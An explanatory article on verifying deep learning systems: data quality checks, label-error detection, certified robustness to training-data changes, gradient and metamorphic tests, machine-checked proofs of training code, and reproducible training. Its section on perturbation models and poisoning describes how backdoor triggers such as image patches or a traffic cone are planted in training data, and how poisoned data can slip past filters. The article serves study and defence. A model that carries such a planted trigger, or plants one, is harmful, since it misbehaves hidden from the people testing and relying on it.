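# Verifying the training data and algorithms of deep learning systems

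## What can be verified in a deep learning system

Deep learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. Programmers write the learning code, but not the rules the finished system uses to recognise a tumour or filter an email. Those rules are encoded in the weights, a large set of numbers that the program adjusts during training. Anyone who wants evidence that such a system is dependable therefore has to examine the training data and the procedure that turned it into weights, as well as the code.

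### How training turns data into a model

A neural network is a mathematical function f(x, θ), where x is an input, such as the pixels of an image, and θ is the set of all the weights. In the simplest design, the feed-forward network, the input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds a constant. Every layer except the last then sets negative results to zero.

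In supervised learning, developers collect a dataset D of examples, each pairing an input with a label, the answer the network should give. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, one small batch of examples at a time. For each batch, the program computes the average gradient, which measures how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss. It then multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights θ, which moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

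A model with a single weight θ might predict a taxi fare by multiplying the distance by θ. If the dataset holds a 1 km ride that cost $3 and a 2 km ride that cost $6, the right weight is 3. With a starting weight of 1, the model predicts $1 and $2. The gradient of the squared error is 2 × (1 − 3) × 1 = −4 for the short ride and 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16 for the long one. These average to −10, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the program raises the weight by 1, to 2. The next steps take it to 2.5 and 2.75, and it settles at 3. Training a large network involves the same kind of arithmetic for all its weights at once.

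Several human decisions surround this calculation. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a pipeline that starts with choosing what to predict, from which measurements and with which loss. Developers then gather the data and split them into three parts: one for training, one for comparing settings such as the learning rate, and one for estimating the error of the final model. They then deploy the model in conditions that may differ from those in the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) writes M(D) for the weights that training on a dataset D produces. M is the training procedure: the architecture, the starting weights, the order of the data, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) and its settings.

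### Why correct code can yield a wrong model

Suppose someone entered the fare for the 2 km ride as $16 instead of $6. The same program, with no bug in it, now moves the weight from 1 to 4, then to 5.5 and 6.25, and settles at 7. It predicts a fare of $70 for a 10 km ride that should cost $30. A correct program should settle at 7, because on the mislabelled data that weight gives a total squared error of 20, while the true weight of 3 gives 100. Testing the program on rides with correct fares would reveal the fault, but reading the code would not.

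In conventional software, a programmer translates requirements into code. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of safety evidence, observes that in machine learning the data "encode the requirements", and concludes that any argument for a model's safety must deal with the data explicitly. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) similarly holds that approval of regulated products cannot rest on traditional software checks alone, because behaviour may depend on training data, model updates and the operating environment.

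The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that a training set may be unavailable to the evaluator or too large to review. Training examples can also interact in ways that are hard to reason about, so even a reviewer who had read all of them might not foresee their combined effect.

### Four questions about data and training

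Verifying a deep learning system involves four questions that must be answered separately: whether the data are fit for the purpose, whether the training algorithm is correct and stable, whether the developer really used these data and this algorithm, and whether the outputs would change if the data had been different.

Ashmore and colleagues list four properties that make data fit for use. The data should be relevant, which a collection of German road signs is not for a car on British roads. They should be complete, meaning that they cover suitable combinations of features; a set of animal photographs in which the background reveals the species is incomplete. They should be balanced, with enough examples of each class, and accurate, which the record of the $16 taxi ride is not.

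An algorithm is correct if the program computes the updates that its specification prescribes. It is stable if replacing one training example can change the result by at most a small, known amount. Correctness is partly a security matter, because an attacker may control the source code, including the random number generator or third-party libraries (NIST, 2025).

Whether the developer used the stated data and algorithm is a question of provenance. It matters because the quality of a dataset is little evidence about a model that was trained on something else, but outsiders usually have only the developer's word. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) points out that model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models, give useful context but are self-declared and supply no evidence that a third party can check.

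The last question is what a model would have predicted if its training data had been different. Any dataset is one draw from a process that could have produced others, and *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) argues that a model trained on a second draw would in principle be just as valid, even where its predictions differ. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical company that uses current staff salaries to predict what to pay a new employee. The model predicts $73,000, but about $78,000 if it is retrained with two labels changed. If each woman's salary in the data could be up to $10,000 higher, to allow for past discrimination, the prediction can fall anywhere between $68,000 and $83,000. The company may have good reason to use the original data, but it can hardly present $73,000 as the only figure the evidence supports.

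### Verification, validation, testing and certification

Authors use "evaluation", "verification", "validation" and "testing" differently, which causes confusion. In NIST's outline, evaluation is the general term. Verification establishes whether a system meets its specification, such as the one in a supplier's contract. Validation establishes whether the system meets the needs of its intended use, which requires knowing the user and the setting. Testing is one of several methods, and consists of measurement by a specified, repeatable procedure.

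Machine learning engineers use "validation" to mean measuring a partly trained model to tune the training algorithm. The development team does this itself, and Ashmore and colleagues warn that it is essentially different from the independent assessment software engineers mean by the word.

The meaning of "certification" has drifted even further. In engineering, it is a procedure that standards organisations and regulators set. For example, *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) combines manual reviews and automated checks into a score from 0 to 100 and sorts the scores into five levels of confidence. Among mathematically minded researchers, a certificate is a proof that a model has some stated property. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*,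 note that such proofs are called either "verification" or "certification". A proof of this kind is neither necessary for an aviation certificate nor sufficient to obtain one.

The definitions of these terms are still changing. NIST defined all of them except certification in a draft evaluation framework and asked for comments on the definitions. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) gives the comment deadline as October 6, 2026.

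A method of proof is sound if it never confirms a false property, and complete if it confirms every true one. Sosnin and colleagues reserve "verification" for methods that are both, and "certification" for methods that are sound but incomplete. Researchers usually accept incompleteness to make a method faster. When a sound but incomplete method fails to certify a model, the model may be fragile, or the method may be too coarse to prove that it is robust.

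### Robustness to changes in the training data

Freiesleben and Grote, two philosophers of science, define robustness as the relative stability of a target under interventions on a modifier. The domain is the set of interventions that count, and the tolerance is how much the target may change. The target is robust if no intervention in the domain would change it by more than the tolerance. Nobody has to carry out the interventions for this to be true.

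A claim that a model is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies in which respect, against what, and to what degree. In the salary example, the target is the proposed salary, the modifier is the training data, and the domain is the set of datasets with higher pay for women. The proposal is robust at a tolerance of $10,000 but not at $5,000. A single dataset in the domain that changes the proposed salary by more than the tolerance breaks robustness, however improbable that dataset is. An estimate of uncertainty would instead weight the datasets by their likelihood.

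According to Freiesleben and Grote, any step in the pipeline can serve as a modifier if it comes before the target. They focus on changes in deployment conditions and set aside deliberate tampering with training data in a footnote, but their definition as written also covers such tampering.

Most research on robustness concerns changes to the input of a finished model, not to its training data. An attacker may add faint noise to a photograph so that the network misclassifies it, or a sensor may be slightly off. Scher and Trügler give the example of an insurer that rejects an applicant and wants to show that slightly different details would not have changed the decision. Their method does not use the training data, and would work equally well on a classifier written by hand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes an adversary who alters the input after training from one who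 alters the data before the learning algorithm receives them.

A guarantee against altered inputs therefore does not protect against altered training data. The guarantee applies to a model with fixed weights, but changing a training example may shift every weight and so every later prediction. The taxi model with the weight of 7 overcharges every passenger, even though it responds smoothly to small errors in distance (an extra 100 metres adds 70 cents).

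### The property to prove

Sosnin and colleagues state robustness to training data as a formal property. Let T(D) be the perturbation model, the set of altered datasets to guard against, and let P be some desirable property of a trained model, such as classifying a given image correctly. The claim to prove is:

for every dataset D′ in T(D), the model M(D′) satisfies P.

An equivalent approach is to find the worst case by maximizing a score J, which rises as the model gets worse, over all the datasets in T(D). If the maximum is below the threshold in P, then P holds for every dataset in T(D).

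Training on every possible dataset is feasible only for toy problems. With 1,000 training examples in two classes, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to flip exactly ten labels, and each would need its own training run. A proof therefore has to cover all of them together. To make this manageable, Sosnin and colleagues fix the starting weights, the order of the data and the training settings. Their guarantees hold only under those assumptions, so a developer who reshuffles the data and trains again needs a new proof.

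The taxi model is small enough to work out by hand. Minimizing squared error gives a weight of (y₁ + 2y₂)/5, where y₁ and y₂ are the two fares. Let T(D) contain every dataset in which one of the correct fares is off by at most $1, and let P be the property that the quote for 10 km stays within $5 of $30. The weight can then range from 2.6 to 3.4 and the quote from $26 to $34, so P holds. A cruder method, sound but incomplete, might let both fares be off at once. It would compute a range of $24 to $36 and fail to certify P, although P is true.

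### Perturbation models and the aims of poisoning

Everything depends on what T(D) contains. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish three perturbation models:

- Bounded changes. Up to n examples may change, each input by no more than a distance ε and each label by no more than ν. Setting ε to zero leaves attacks on labels only; setting ν to zero gives "clean-label" attacks, which alter the inputs and leave the labels alone.
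- Removal. Up to n examples disappear. This matters when people exercise a legal right to have their data erased.
- Replacement. Up to n examples give way to entirely new ones. It covers attackers who insert whatever they like, and it is also the setting for privacy guarantees about swapping one person's record for another's.

The result can depend on which changes to the training data are allowed. If one of the two correct taxi rides is removed, the weight stays at 3 and the quoted fare does not change. If an attacker can replace a ride with one at any fare, the quoted fare can change by more than any finite tolerance.

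T(D) can also describe errors or bias in the data rather than an attack. Meyer and colleagues use such sets for scales that are inaccurate by up to 5 grams and for a spam dataset in which a manual check suggests that 2% of the labels are wrong. In another of their cases, a minority group may be missing up to 20 records, so T(D) has to include datasets with added examples, which none of the three models above describes exactly. They also stress that there is no single right choice of T(D). Someone who thinks that a pay gap comes from underpaying women will choose a different set from someone who thinks that men are overpaid, and may reach a different conclusion about the same prediction.

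Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change what the trained model does. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by aim, with a different score J for each aim.

An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse in general, so J can usually detect the damage by counting errors on a test set. NIST calls this availability poisoning and describes an early case in which attackers planted emails in a spam filter's training data. The emails were labelled as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, so the filter began to block legitimate messages.

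Targeted attacks change a model's behaviour on a few chosen inputs and leave the rest as it was. An attacker who controls labels may need only a handful of mislabelled examples to teach the model the wrong label for those inputs. Overall accuracy barely changes, which is one reason NIST considers these attacks notoriously hard to defend against.

A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The first one for image classifiers, in 2017, added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. In another case that Sosnin and colleagues cite, a traffic cone was the trigger for a system that detects road lanes. The attacker has to alter the training data and later present the trigger. Until then, the model behaves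 normally, so a test set without the trigger will not expose the backdoor.

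## Checking the training data itself

A team checking a dataset can start with automated tests that run on every record in minutes. Later checks need trained models, outside information and human judgement, and their results are less certain.

### Format and range

The first check compares each record with a written description of the fields it should contain, their types and their permitted values. For taxi rides, the description might require a distance above zero and a fare between $2 and $200. The check then lists every ride with a missing fare, a negative distance or a date where a number belongs. In *Training data quality*, a report from an industrial research project, Pölönen, Merilinna and colleagues (2020) name missing values, outliers and imbalance among the causes of poor data. Their planned tool would first prepare the data, then describe them, plot them and select examples.

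Such checks cover every record and give an exact result, but a permitted value can still be wrong. The mistaken $16 fare for the 2 km ride is well within the range, so it would pass. A limit of $5 per kilometre would catch it, but might also reject a correct fare for a ride through heavy traffic.

### Duplicates and overlap with the test set

A test shows how a model handles new cases only if the test cases are new. The next check therefore looks for examples that occur in both the training set and the test set. Exact copies are easy to find because identical files produce identical fingerprints, but near-copies take more work.

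Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, looked for near-copies in a standard benchmark for classifying documents. The benchmark has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter and invoice, all from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. For each test page, an image model picked out the ten most similar training pages. A second program then compared each pair in detail and counted the two pages as duplicates if at least 100 visual features matched and their texts were sufficiently similar. The rule also covers two copies of one form with different entries, since the layout largely reveals the type of document.

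By this measure, 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate in the training set. On pairs the researchers had judged by hand, the method produced no false duplicates but missed 17% of the real ones, so the true share is probably higher. The validation pages overlapped with the training set at almost the same rate, so the duplicates are spread through the whole collection, and dividing the pages again would not help.

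Developers of language models look for shared runs of words instead. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a small language model, rejected a training text if it shared both a 13-word run and a long enough sequence with a test question. The final check removed 23 texts. The study calls this an engineering control and "not a proof of zero contamination". *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora for 13-word runs from 12 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the questions matched in any sample. Questions absent from a sample may still occur elsewhere in the corpus.

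*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) examined web text that language models had rephrased for use in training. In the worst case, 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents (0.057%) shared a ten-word run with a benchmark. The count is exact for copied wording, but it can miss reworded or translated test questions, which can give away the answer without sharing any long run of words. This limits what can be concluded from the result, because rephrasing tends to break up such runs.

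### Label errors

Reviewing every label by hand is slow, so developers often use a trained model to pick out suspicious ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used method. It needs only the existing labels and a model's predicted probabilities, and it works in five steps:

1. Divide the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict the fourth, then rotate, so that every example gets probabilities from a model that did not train on it.
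2. For each class j, compute a threshold t(j): the average probability of class j over all examples labelled j.
3. Build a table C. The entry C(i, j) is the number of examples labelled i whose probability for class j is at least t(j). An example that reaches several thresholds counts only for its most probable class. One that reaches none is left out.
4. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of examples with that label. For i ≠ j, the scaled entry estimates how many examples labelled i really belong to class j.
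5. Rank the examples by how far the probability of the given label falls short of the most probable alternative. Remove or recheck as many as the estimate indicates, starting with the largest gaps.

Suppose a dataset has 100 photos labelled "fox" and 100 labelled "dog", and the thresholds are 0.6 for fox and 0.8 for dog. A photo labelled "fox" with a dog probability of 0.85 counts as a probable dog. One with probabilities of 0.55 for dog and 0.45 for fox counts as neither. If 60 of the photos labelled "fox" count as foxes and 15 as dogs, the estimated number of wrong labels among the 100 is 15/75 × 100 = 20. The separate thresholds compensate for models that are more confident about some classes than others.

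The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular example. Foxes may often be mislabeled as dogs, but a blurred photo of a fox must be no more likely to be mislabeled this way than a sharp one. Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if this assumption holds, each label is more likely for its own class than for any other, and the errors in the model's probabilities stay within certain limits. A team can rarely confirm these conditions for real data.

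*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the method to ten popular datasets and had five crowd workers review each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, where workers reviewed only a random sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

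| Dataset | Content | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photos, 10 classes | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photos, 100 classes | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photos of objects | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photos | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
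| 20 Newsgroups | online posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average error rate is at least 3.3%, and may be higher because nobody checked the labels that the method had not flagged. On average, the workers confirmed only 51% of the flagged errors. Some of the false alarms were unusual but correctly labelled examples, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit. Deleting flagged examples without looking at them may therefore remove rare cases that the model needs.

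*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) measured how many wrong labels such methods miss. Each method flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, so a perfect method would have found them all. On image datasets with real labelling mistakes, even the best method for each dataset missed between 13% and 33% of the wrong labels. On Food-101N, a set of food photos with 18.5% wrong labels, the versions of confident learning missed between 44% and 70%. No method was best in every test. The most consistent one averages a model's predictions over all of training before comparing them with the labels.

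Label errors are hardest to detect when they are frequent and follow a pattern. Seven student volunteers spent about two years reading all 400,000 tobacco documents for Larson and Leach and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The error rate was 1.5% for résumés but 31% for letters, and most of the documents wrongly labelled "letter" were memos. On the test pages, confident learning found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. A model trained on thousands of memos labelled "letter" learns to classify such memos as letters, so its predictions match the wrong labels.

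### Coverage of the conditions of use

For a coverage check, engineers list the conditions in which the system must work, such as the weather, the patient's age or the type of scanner, and record which of them each example represents. A program then counts the examples for each combination. The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten conditions with three possible values each give 59,049, so engineers usually have to decide which gaps matter and whether to fill them with new data. Pölönen and colleagues consider a set of brain scans with too few small tumours on the left side. They suggest shrinking and moving the tumour in the outline of an existing scan, then generating a synthetic image that matches the new outline.

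Counting the examples for each listed condition cannot reveal a gap in a condition that nobody listed. The tobacco documents are spread evenly across 16 categories, with about 25,000 pages in each, but 92% of the pages still carry an identification code stamped by lawyers. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on features of these codes alone, and it picked the right category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. When they erased the codes, a published model that uses whole pages lost 11 percentage points of accuracy, so it had relied partly on marks that documents from elsewhere would not have.

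All the pages also come from one industry and date from 2006 or earlier. On documents from other sources, models that use only the page image were 16 to 28 points less accurate. This drop is better evidence about coverage than any count, but measuring it required new documents, which also represent only the sources the researchers thought of.

### Origin and licence

The origin check starts with a list of the sources that gives the exact version of each and the terms on which its owner released it. The team compares those terms with what it plans to do with the data. *L20-Edu-135M* relies on such a list and requires anyone who releases the data to respect the licence and conditions of every source.

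A licence entry shows what the supplier declared, which may be wrong. For example, a website can attach a free licence to photographs that belong to someone else. The study also warns that web text can contain personal or copyrighted material even after filtering, and that its own process may not remove all of it. Permission may also depend on the purpose. According to Pölönen and colleagues, medical images collected under the EU's data protection law can be used only for the purposes originally defined.

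The tobacco documents became public through court cases, and people have copied them widely since, but Larson and Leach still found sensitive personal data on nearly 16,000 pages, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. The people concerned had not agreed to let these records be used for machine learning.

Knowing where the data came from also helps a team decide what to look for. The duplicates arose because several scanning campaigns copied the same pages, and the identification codes were added because the lawsuits required numbered evidence. A cryptographic record can show that nobody has altered the files since a given date, but not that they were sound on that date.

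### Signs of tampering

The usual defence against planted examples is to remove outliers, meaning examples that lie unusually far from the rest. This can limit the damage even when it removes none of the planted examples. Suppose a taxi company has 100 honest rides of 1 km at $3, and rejects any fare that differs from $3 by more than $1. An attacker who adds 30 rides can then charge at most $4 for each. If they all cost $4, training on all 130 rides gives a weight of 3.23, so the model quotes $32.31 for a 10 km ride that should cost $30.

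*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates such limits for classifiers with two classes. The attacker knows the defence and all n honest examples, and adds εn poisoned ones. The defender trains only on the examples inside a permitted region F. In the experiments, F excluded any example too far from the average of its class, measured either by straight-line distance or by distance along the line joining the two class averages.

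For any weights θ, let

U(θ) = (average loss on the honest examples) + ε × (largest loss on any example in F).

If θ is fixed, the attacker does best by placing every poisoned example at the worst point in F, which gives the second term. The defender then looks for the θ that minimizes U(θ). This minimum is an approximate upper limit on the trained model's loss on new data, whatever examples the attacker adds.

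The limit depends on two assumptions. The dataset must be large enough for the loss on the honest training examples to be close to the loss on new ones. Removing outliers from the honest data must also have little effect on the model.

The first experiments gave the defender the true class averages. On two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, the attacker added poisoned examples equal to 30% of the honest ones. None of the attacks pushed the error rate above 4%, and the calculated limits were 7% and 10%. Film reviews were much easier to attack, and 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The review task used 89,527 words as features, which gave the attacker many more ways to build a harmful example that stayed inside F.

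In practice, the defender has to estimate the averages from data that may already contain poison. If the taxi company measures each fare against the average of all 130 rides, the planted rides raise that average. The attacker can then charge $4.30 and push the weight to 3.30. The effect was much larger in the image tasks, where the error with 30% poisoned data reached 40% for the digits and 22% for the dogs and fish. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both tasks when the poisoned share was at most 5%.

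These limits do not carry over to deep learning. The proof requires a convex loss, for which training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. Deep networks have non-convex losses, so an attacker might steer training towards a bad solution. The calculation also needs a clean copy of the data, which a team under attack does not have, so the method is best suited to comparing defences at the design stage. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reports that later attacks defeated defences of this kind.

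Another option is to train a detector on examples of poisoned data. Gupta and Passerone built detectors for three kinds of attack on images, in a system that lets users add more (*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, 2026). This design suits known attacks best, because someone has to recognise a new attack before they can build a detector for it. Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported tests in which harmful data passed safety screening and still made a model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, October 2026).

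### Datasets too large to read

LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models, contains 5.85 billion images with captions. Seven people took about two years to review 400,000 pages of the tobacco documents. If each captioned image took as long as a page, one person would need about 200,000 years to review LAION-5B.

Its creators used automatic filters instead. According to Gupta and Passerone, a program collected 20 to 30 billion links to images with accompanying text from web archives. Removing broken and invalid items left 12 to 15 billion. A model called CLIP then scored how well each text matched its image, and the creators dropped the pairs with low scores.

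This kind of filtering makes data more useful. DataComp, a benchmark for filtering methods, starts with 12.8 billion image-text pairs and trains the same type of model on whatever each filter keeps. A model trained on a filtered set of about a billion pairs classified 79.2% of ImageNet photos correctly, 3.7 percentage points more than OpenAI's original CLIP.

However, such a score measures average performance, which targeted attacks and backdoors barely change. A poisoned image with a fitting caption would also get a high matching score, so this filter would tend to keep it.

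### What can be verified outright

A program can fully verify a property of the data if a fixed rule can decide it for every record. Such properties include formats, value ranges, exact copies, shared runs of words and the presence of a licence entry. Checking a larger dataset mainly takes more computation, and filters already process billions of web pages.

People can check only a sample of a large dataset by hand. Reviewers who find no fault in 1,000 randomly chosen examples can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of the dataset is faulty. In LAION-5B, 0.3% is about 17.5 million pairs. That may be acceptable for ordinary label errors, but sampling is a weak defence against deliberate tampering because, as Steinhardt and colleagues note, a single poisoned example can in some cases change a model arbitrarily.

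Samples can also mislead about common faults. An earlier sample of 16,000 tobacco documents suggested that 8.1% of the training labels were wrong, excluding pages with several valid labels. The full review found 9.0%, a difference that sampling error alone does not explain. Larson and Leach suggest that only someone who reads a whole category will notice some patterns. For example, reviewers read many pages before they noticed that press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation".

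Other properties cannot be computed and require judgement, even from someone who reads all the data. The tobacco dataset came without definitions of its categories, so the researchers had to write their own, and the 10.5% error rate applies only under those definitions. Reviewers who applied the same definitions still disagreed on some pages. Whether the data are relevant and cover the right conditions also depends on what the system is for. A team can document and defend its judgements on such questions.

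No inspection can show that a dataset is free of tampering, because a planted example may look exactly like an honest one.

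## Checking the training algorithm

Errors in training can produce a faulty model even when the data is perfect. Tests and proofs of the code can find programming errors. But code without bugs can still be unstable, meaning that a single training example can change the resulting model too much.

Programming errors are hard to notice because a faulty training program usually still produces a model. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, point out that poor results can also come from noisy data, an unsuitable model or numerical errors. Developers tend to blame one of these, so a bug can survive indefinitely. In one case, a user of Theano, a deep learning library then almost ten years old, reported that a model's loss kept growing in the middle of training. The developers agreed that the cause was probably a bug only after various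 experiments and comparisons with other systems.

### Gradient checks

Much of the difficult code in a training program computes gradients. A gradient check compares the program's answer with a direct measurement. The tester raises one weight θ by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and computes

(loss(θ + h) − loss(θ − h)) / 2h.

The taxi model has a weight of 1. Its average squared error is 9.90025 when the weight is raised to 1.01 and 10.10025 when it is lowered to 0.99. Dividing the difference in error, −0.2, by the difference in weight, 0.02, gives −10, the same gradient as before.

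The check needs two loss calculations per weight, so in a large network engineers usually test only a sample of the weights. They also have to choose the test points carefully. Selsam and colleagues give the example of softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a function used in neural networks. A programmer writes its gradient as 1/(1 + eˣ), but the correct formula is eˣ/(1 + eˣ). Both formulas give 0.5 at x = 0, so a check at that point would pass. At x = 2, the correct value is 0.88, but the program returns 0.12.

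### Metamorphic tests

A gradient check doesn't test the rest of the program, such as the code that averages the gradients and updates the weights. Testing that code is harder because developers rarely know which weights a correct program would produce. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by changing the input in a way whose effect on the result is known. If all the taxi fares are in cents instead of dollars, the final weight should be 100 times larger. If every ride appears in the dataset twice, the average gradient stays the same, and so should the weights.

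Suppose a programmer forgot to divide by the number of rides, so the program adds the gradients instead of averaging them. On the two taxi rides, the sum is −20, and the weight goes from 1 to the correct value, 3, in one step. The faulty program reaches the correct weight faster than the correct program does, and no test of the fares it predicts would reveal the error. If every ride is entered twice, the sum is −40 and the weight goes from 1 to 5. The next step takes it back to 1, and it alternates between 1 and 5 forever.

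These tests find only the bugs that break a chosen relation. A program that used a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.1 would pass both. Testers also have to accept small differences in results, because rounding may make even a correct program return slightly different numbers when it adds the same values in another order. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), whose *CertiSum* is a method for exactly repeatable training, warn that such tolerances could let many incorrect low-level routines pass.

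### Machine-checked proofs of training code

Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs that someone tries, a proof can cover every possible input. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a developer writes the program, a theorem stating what the program should compute, and a proof of the theorem. A small checking program then verifies every step of the proof. The proof for the faulty softplus code fails at the equation 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is false for most values of x. The programmer can also see from the right-hand side what the code should have been.

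Selsam and colleagues used this approach in 2017 to build Certigrad, a system for training networks that make random choices as they compute. Their main theorem is that the gradients Certigrad samples are correct on average. While working on the proof, they found two errors in the code that stores intermediate results for reuse. Certigrad trained an image model as well as Google's TensorFlow library did and took 7% longer per pass through the data.

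The theorem is about exact real numbers, but the running program used rounded ones and relied on an unverified library for matrix arithmetic. The mathematical assumptions also need care, because a single false one can make anything provable. For example, assuming that x/x = 1 without requiring x to be nonzero leads to a proof that 0 = 1.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to current network designs, including the attention layers of language models. It proves that backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients by working backwards from the loss, gives the exact derivative of the whole network if the derivative rule for each operation is correct. Operations with a kink, such as setting negative numbers to zero, need extra conditions.

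TorchLean also contains a bit-by-bit definition of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so its proofs can account for rounding. Running a program on that definition is very slow. One small stage in training a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. TorchLean can call GPU routines for speed, but George and colleagues state that the proof does not cover them.

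Such routines can be wrong. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) describes faults in how PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, multiplies very large matrices on Apple GPUs. The faults occur in 11 releases and raise no error message. A proof about the training code would not reveal them, because they are in the software that the code relies on.

### Why two runs of the same code differ

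Training a model twice usually gives different results even when nothing is wrong, which makes it harder to find errors by comparing the two runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) divides the causes of these differences into random choices in the software and variation in the hardware.

The training software uses random numbers to shuffle the data and to temporarily switch off parts of the network, a technique called dropout. A starting value called the seed determines these numbers, so a developer can repeat them by fixing the seed, but only on similar equipment. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that the same seed produces different random numbers on an Apple GPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an ordinary processor.

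The hardware causes differences because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different sums for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and does the same after adding the second 0.4. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

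A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units. In some routines each unit adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing. The order can also change with the number of GPUs, or when the software times several routines and picks the fastest.

*DASH* (2026), a study of attention routines, found that gradients varied by only around 0.0001 from run to run, but such differences can grow over a whole training run. *Silent Failures* cites a 2020 study by Pham and colleagues in which this kind of variation alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. Coarser number formats are more sensitive to these differences. When Rhyner and colleagues split a language model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens (words or parts of words) changed in a 4-bit format as in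 a 16-bit format.

### What exact repetition costs

If correct runs can differ, a developer cannot easily tell whether rounding or a bug caused a difference between two runs. Making runs exactly repeatable removes this doubt and lets outsiders check training steps by replaying them. The overhead depends on what may change between the runs.

Making a training run repeatable on the same equipment adds little computation. PyTorch has settings that make training repeatable on one platform and one release, but not across GPU designs or versions of the library. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% for NVIDIA's own system. Large developers already train models this way. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end.

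Getting identical results on different kinds of hardware slows training much more. Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, so that anyone can repeat any training step on an ordinary processor or on an NVIDIA or Apple GPU. Their software adds numbers in the same order on all hardware and computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. Training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with ordinary PyTorch, depending on the number of machines, even though the software used a faster 8-bit format and PyTorch used a 16-bit one. When both used the 16-bit format, the software was about 12 times slower on one machine.

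CertiSum avoids much of this overhead by checking whether the order of addition matters. If a sum never needs rounding, every order gives the same result. Products of 4-bit numbers have few digits, and in one test 99.2% of matrix multiplication results fitted into the 24 binary digits available. CertiSum uses a quick check to identify most of these cases and computes the others exactly with slower routines. It took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than ordinary 4-bit training on larger inputs, and up to 77.3% longer on smaller ones. In 200-step tests, it produced identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs.

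Exact repetition does not make a program correct. The PyTorch faults on Apple GPUs also repeat exactly.

### Uniform stability

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) uses uniform stability to measure how much a training algorithm depends on single examples. Uniform stability is the largest change in a model's loss that replacing one training example can cause, across all datasets and inputs. Each loss is averaged over the random choices made in training before the two are compared.

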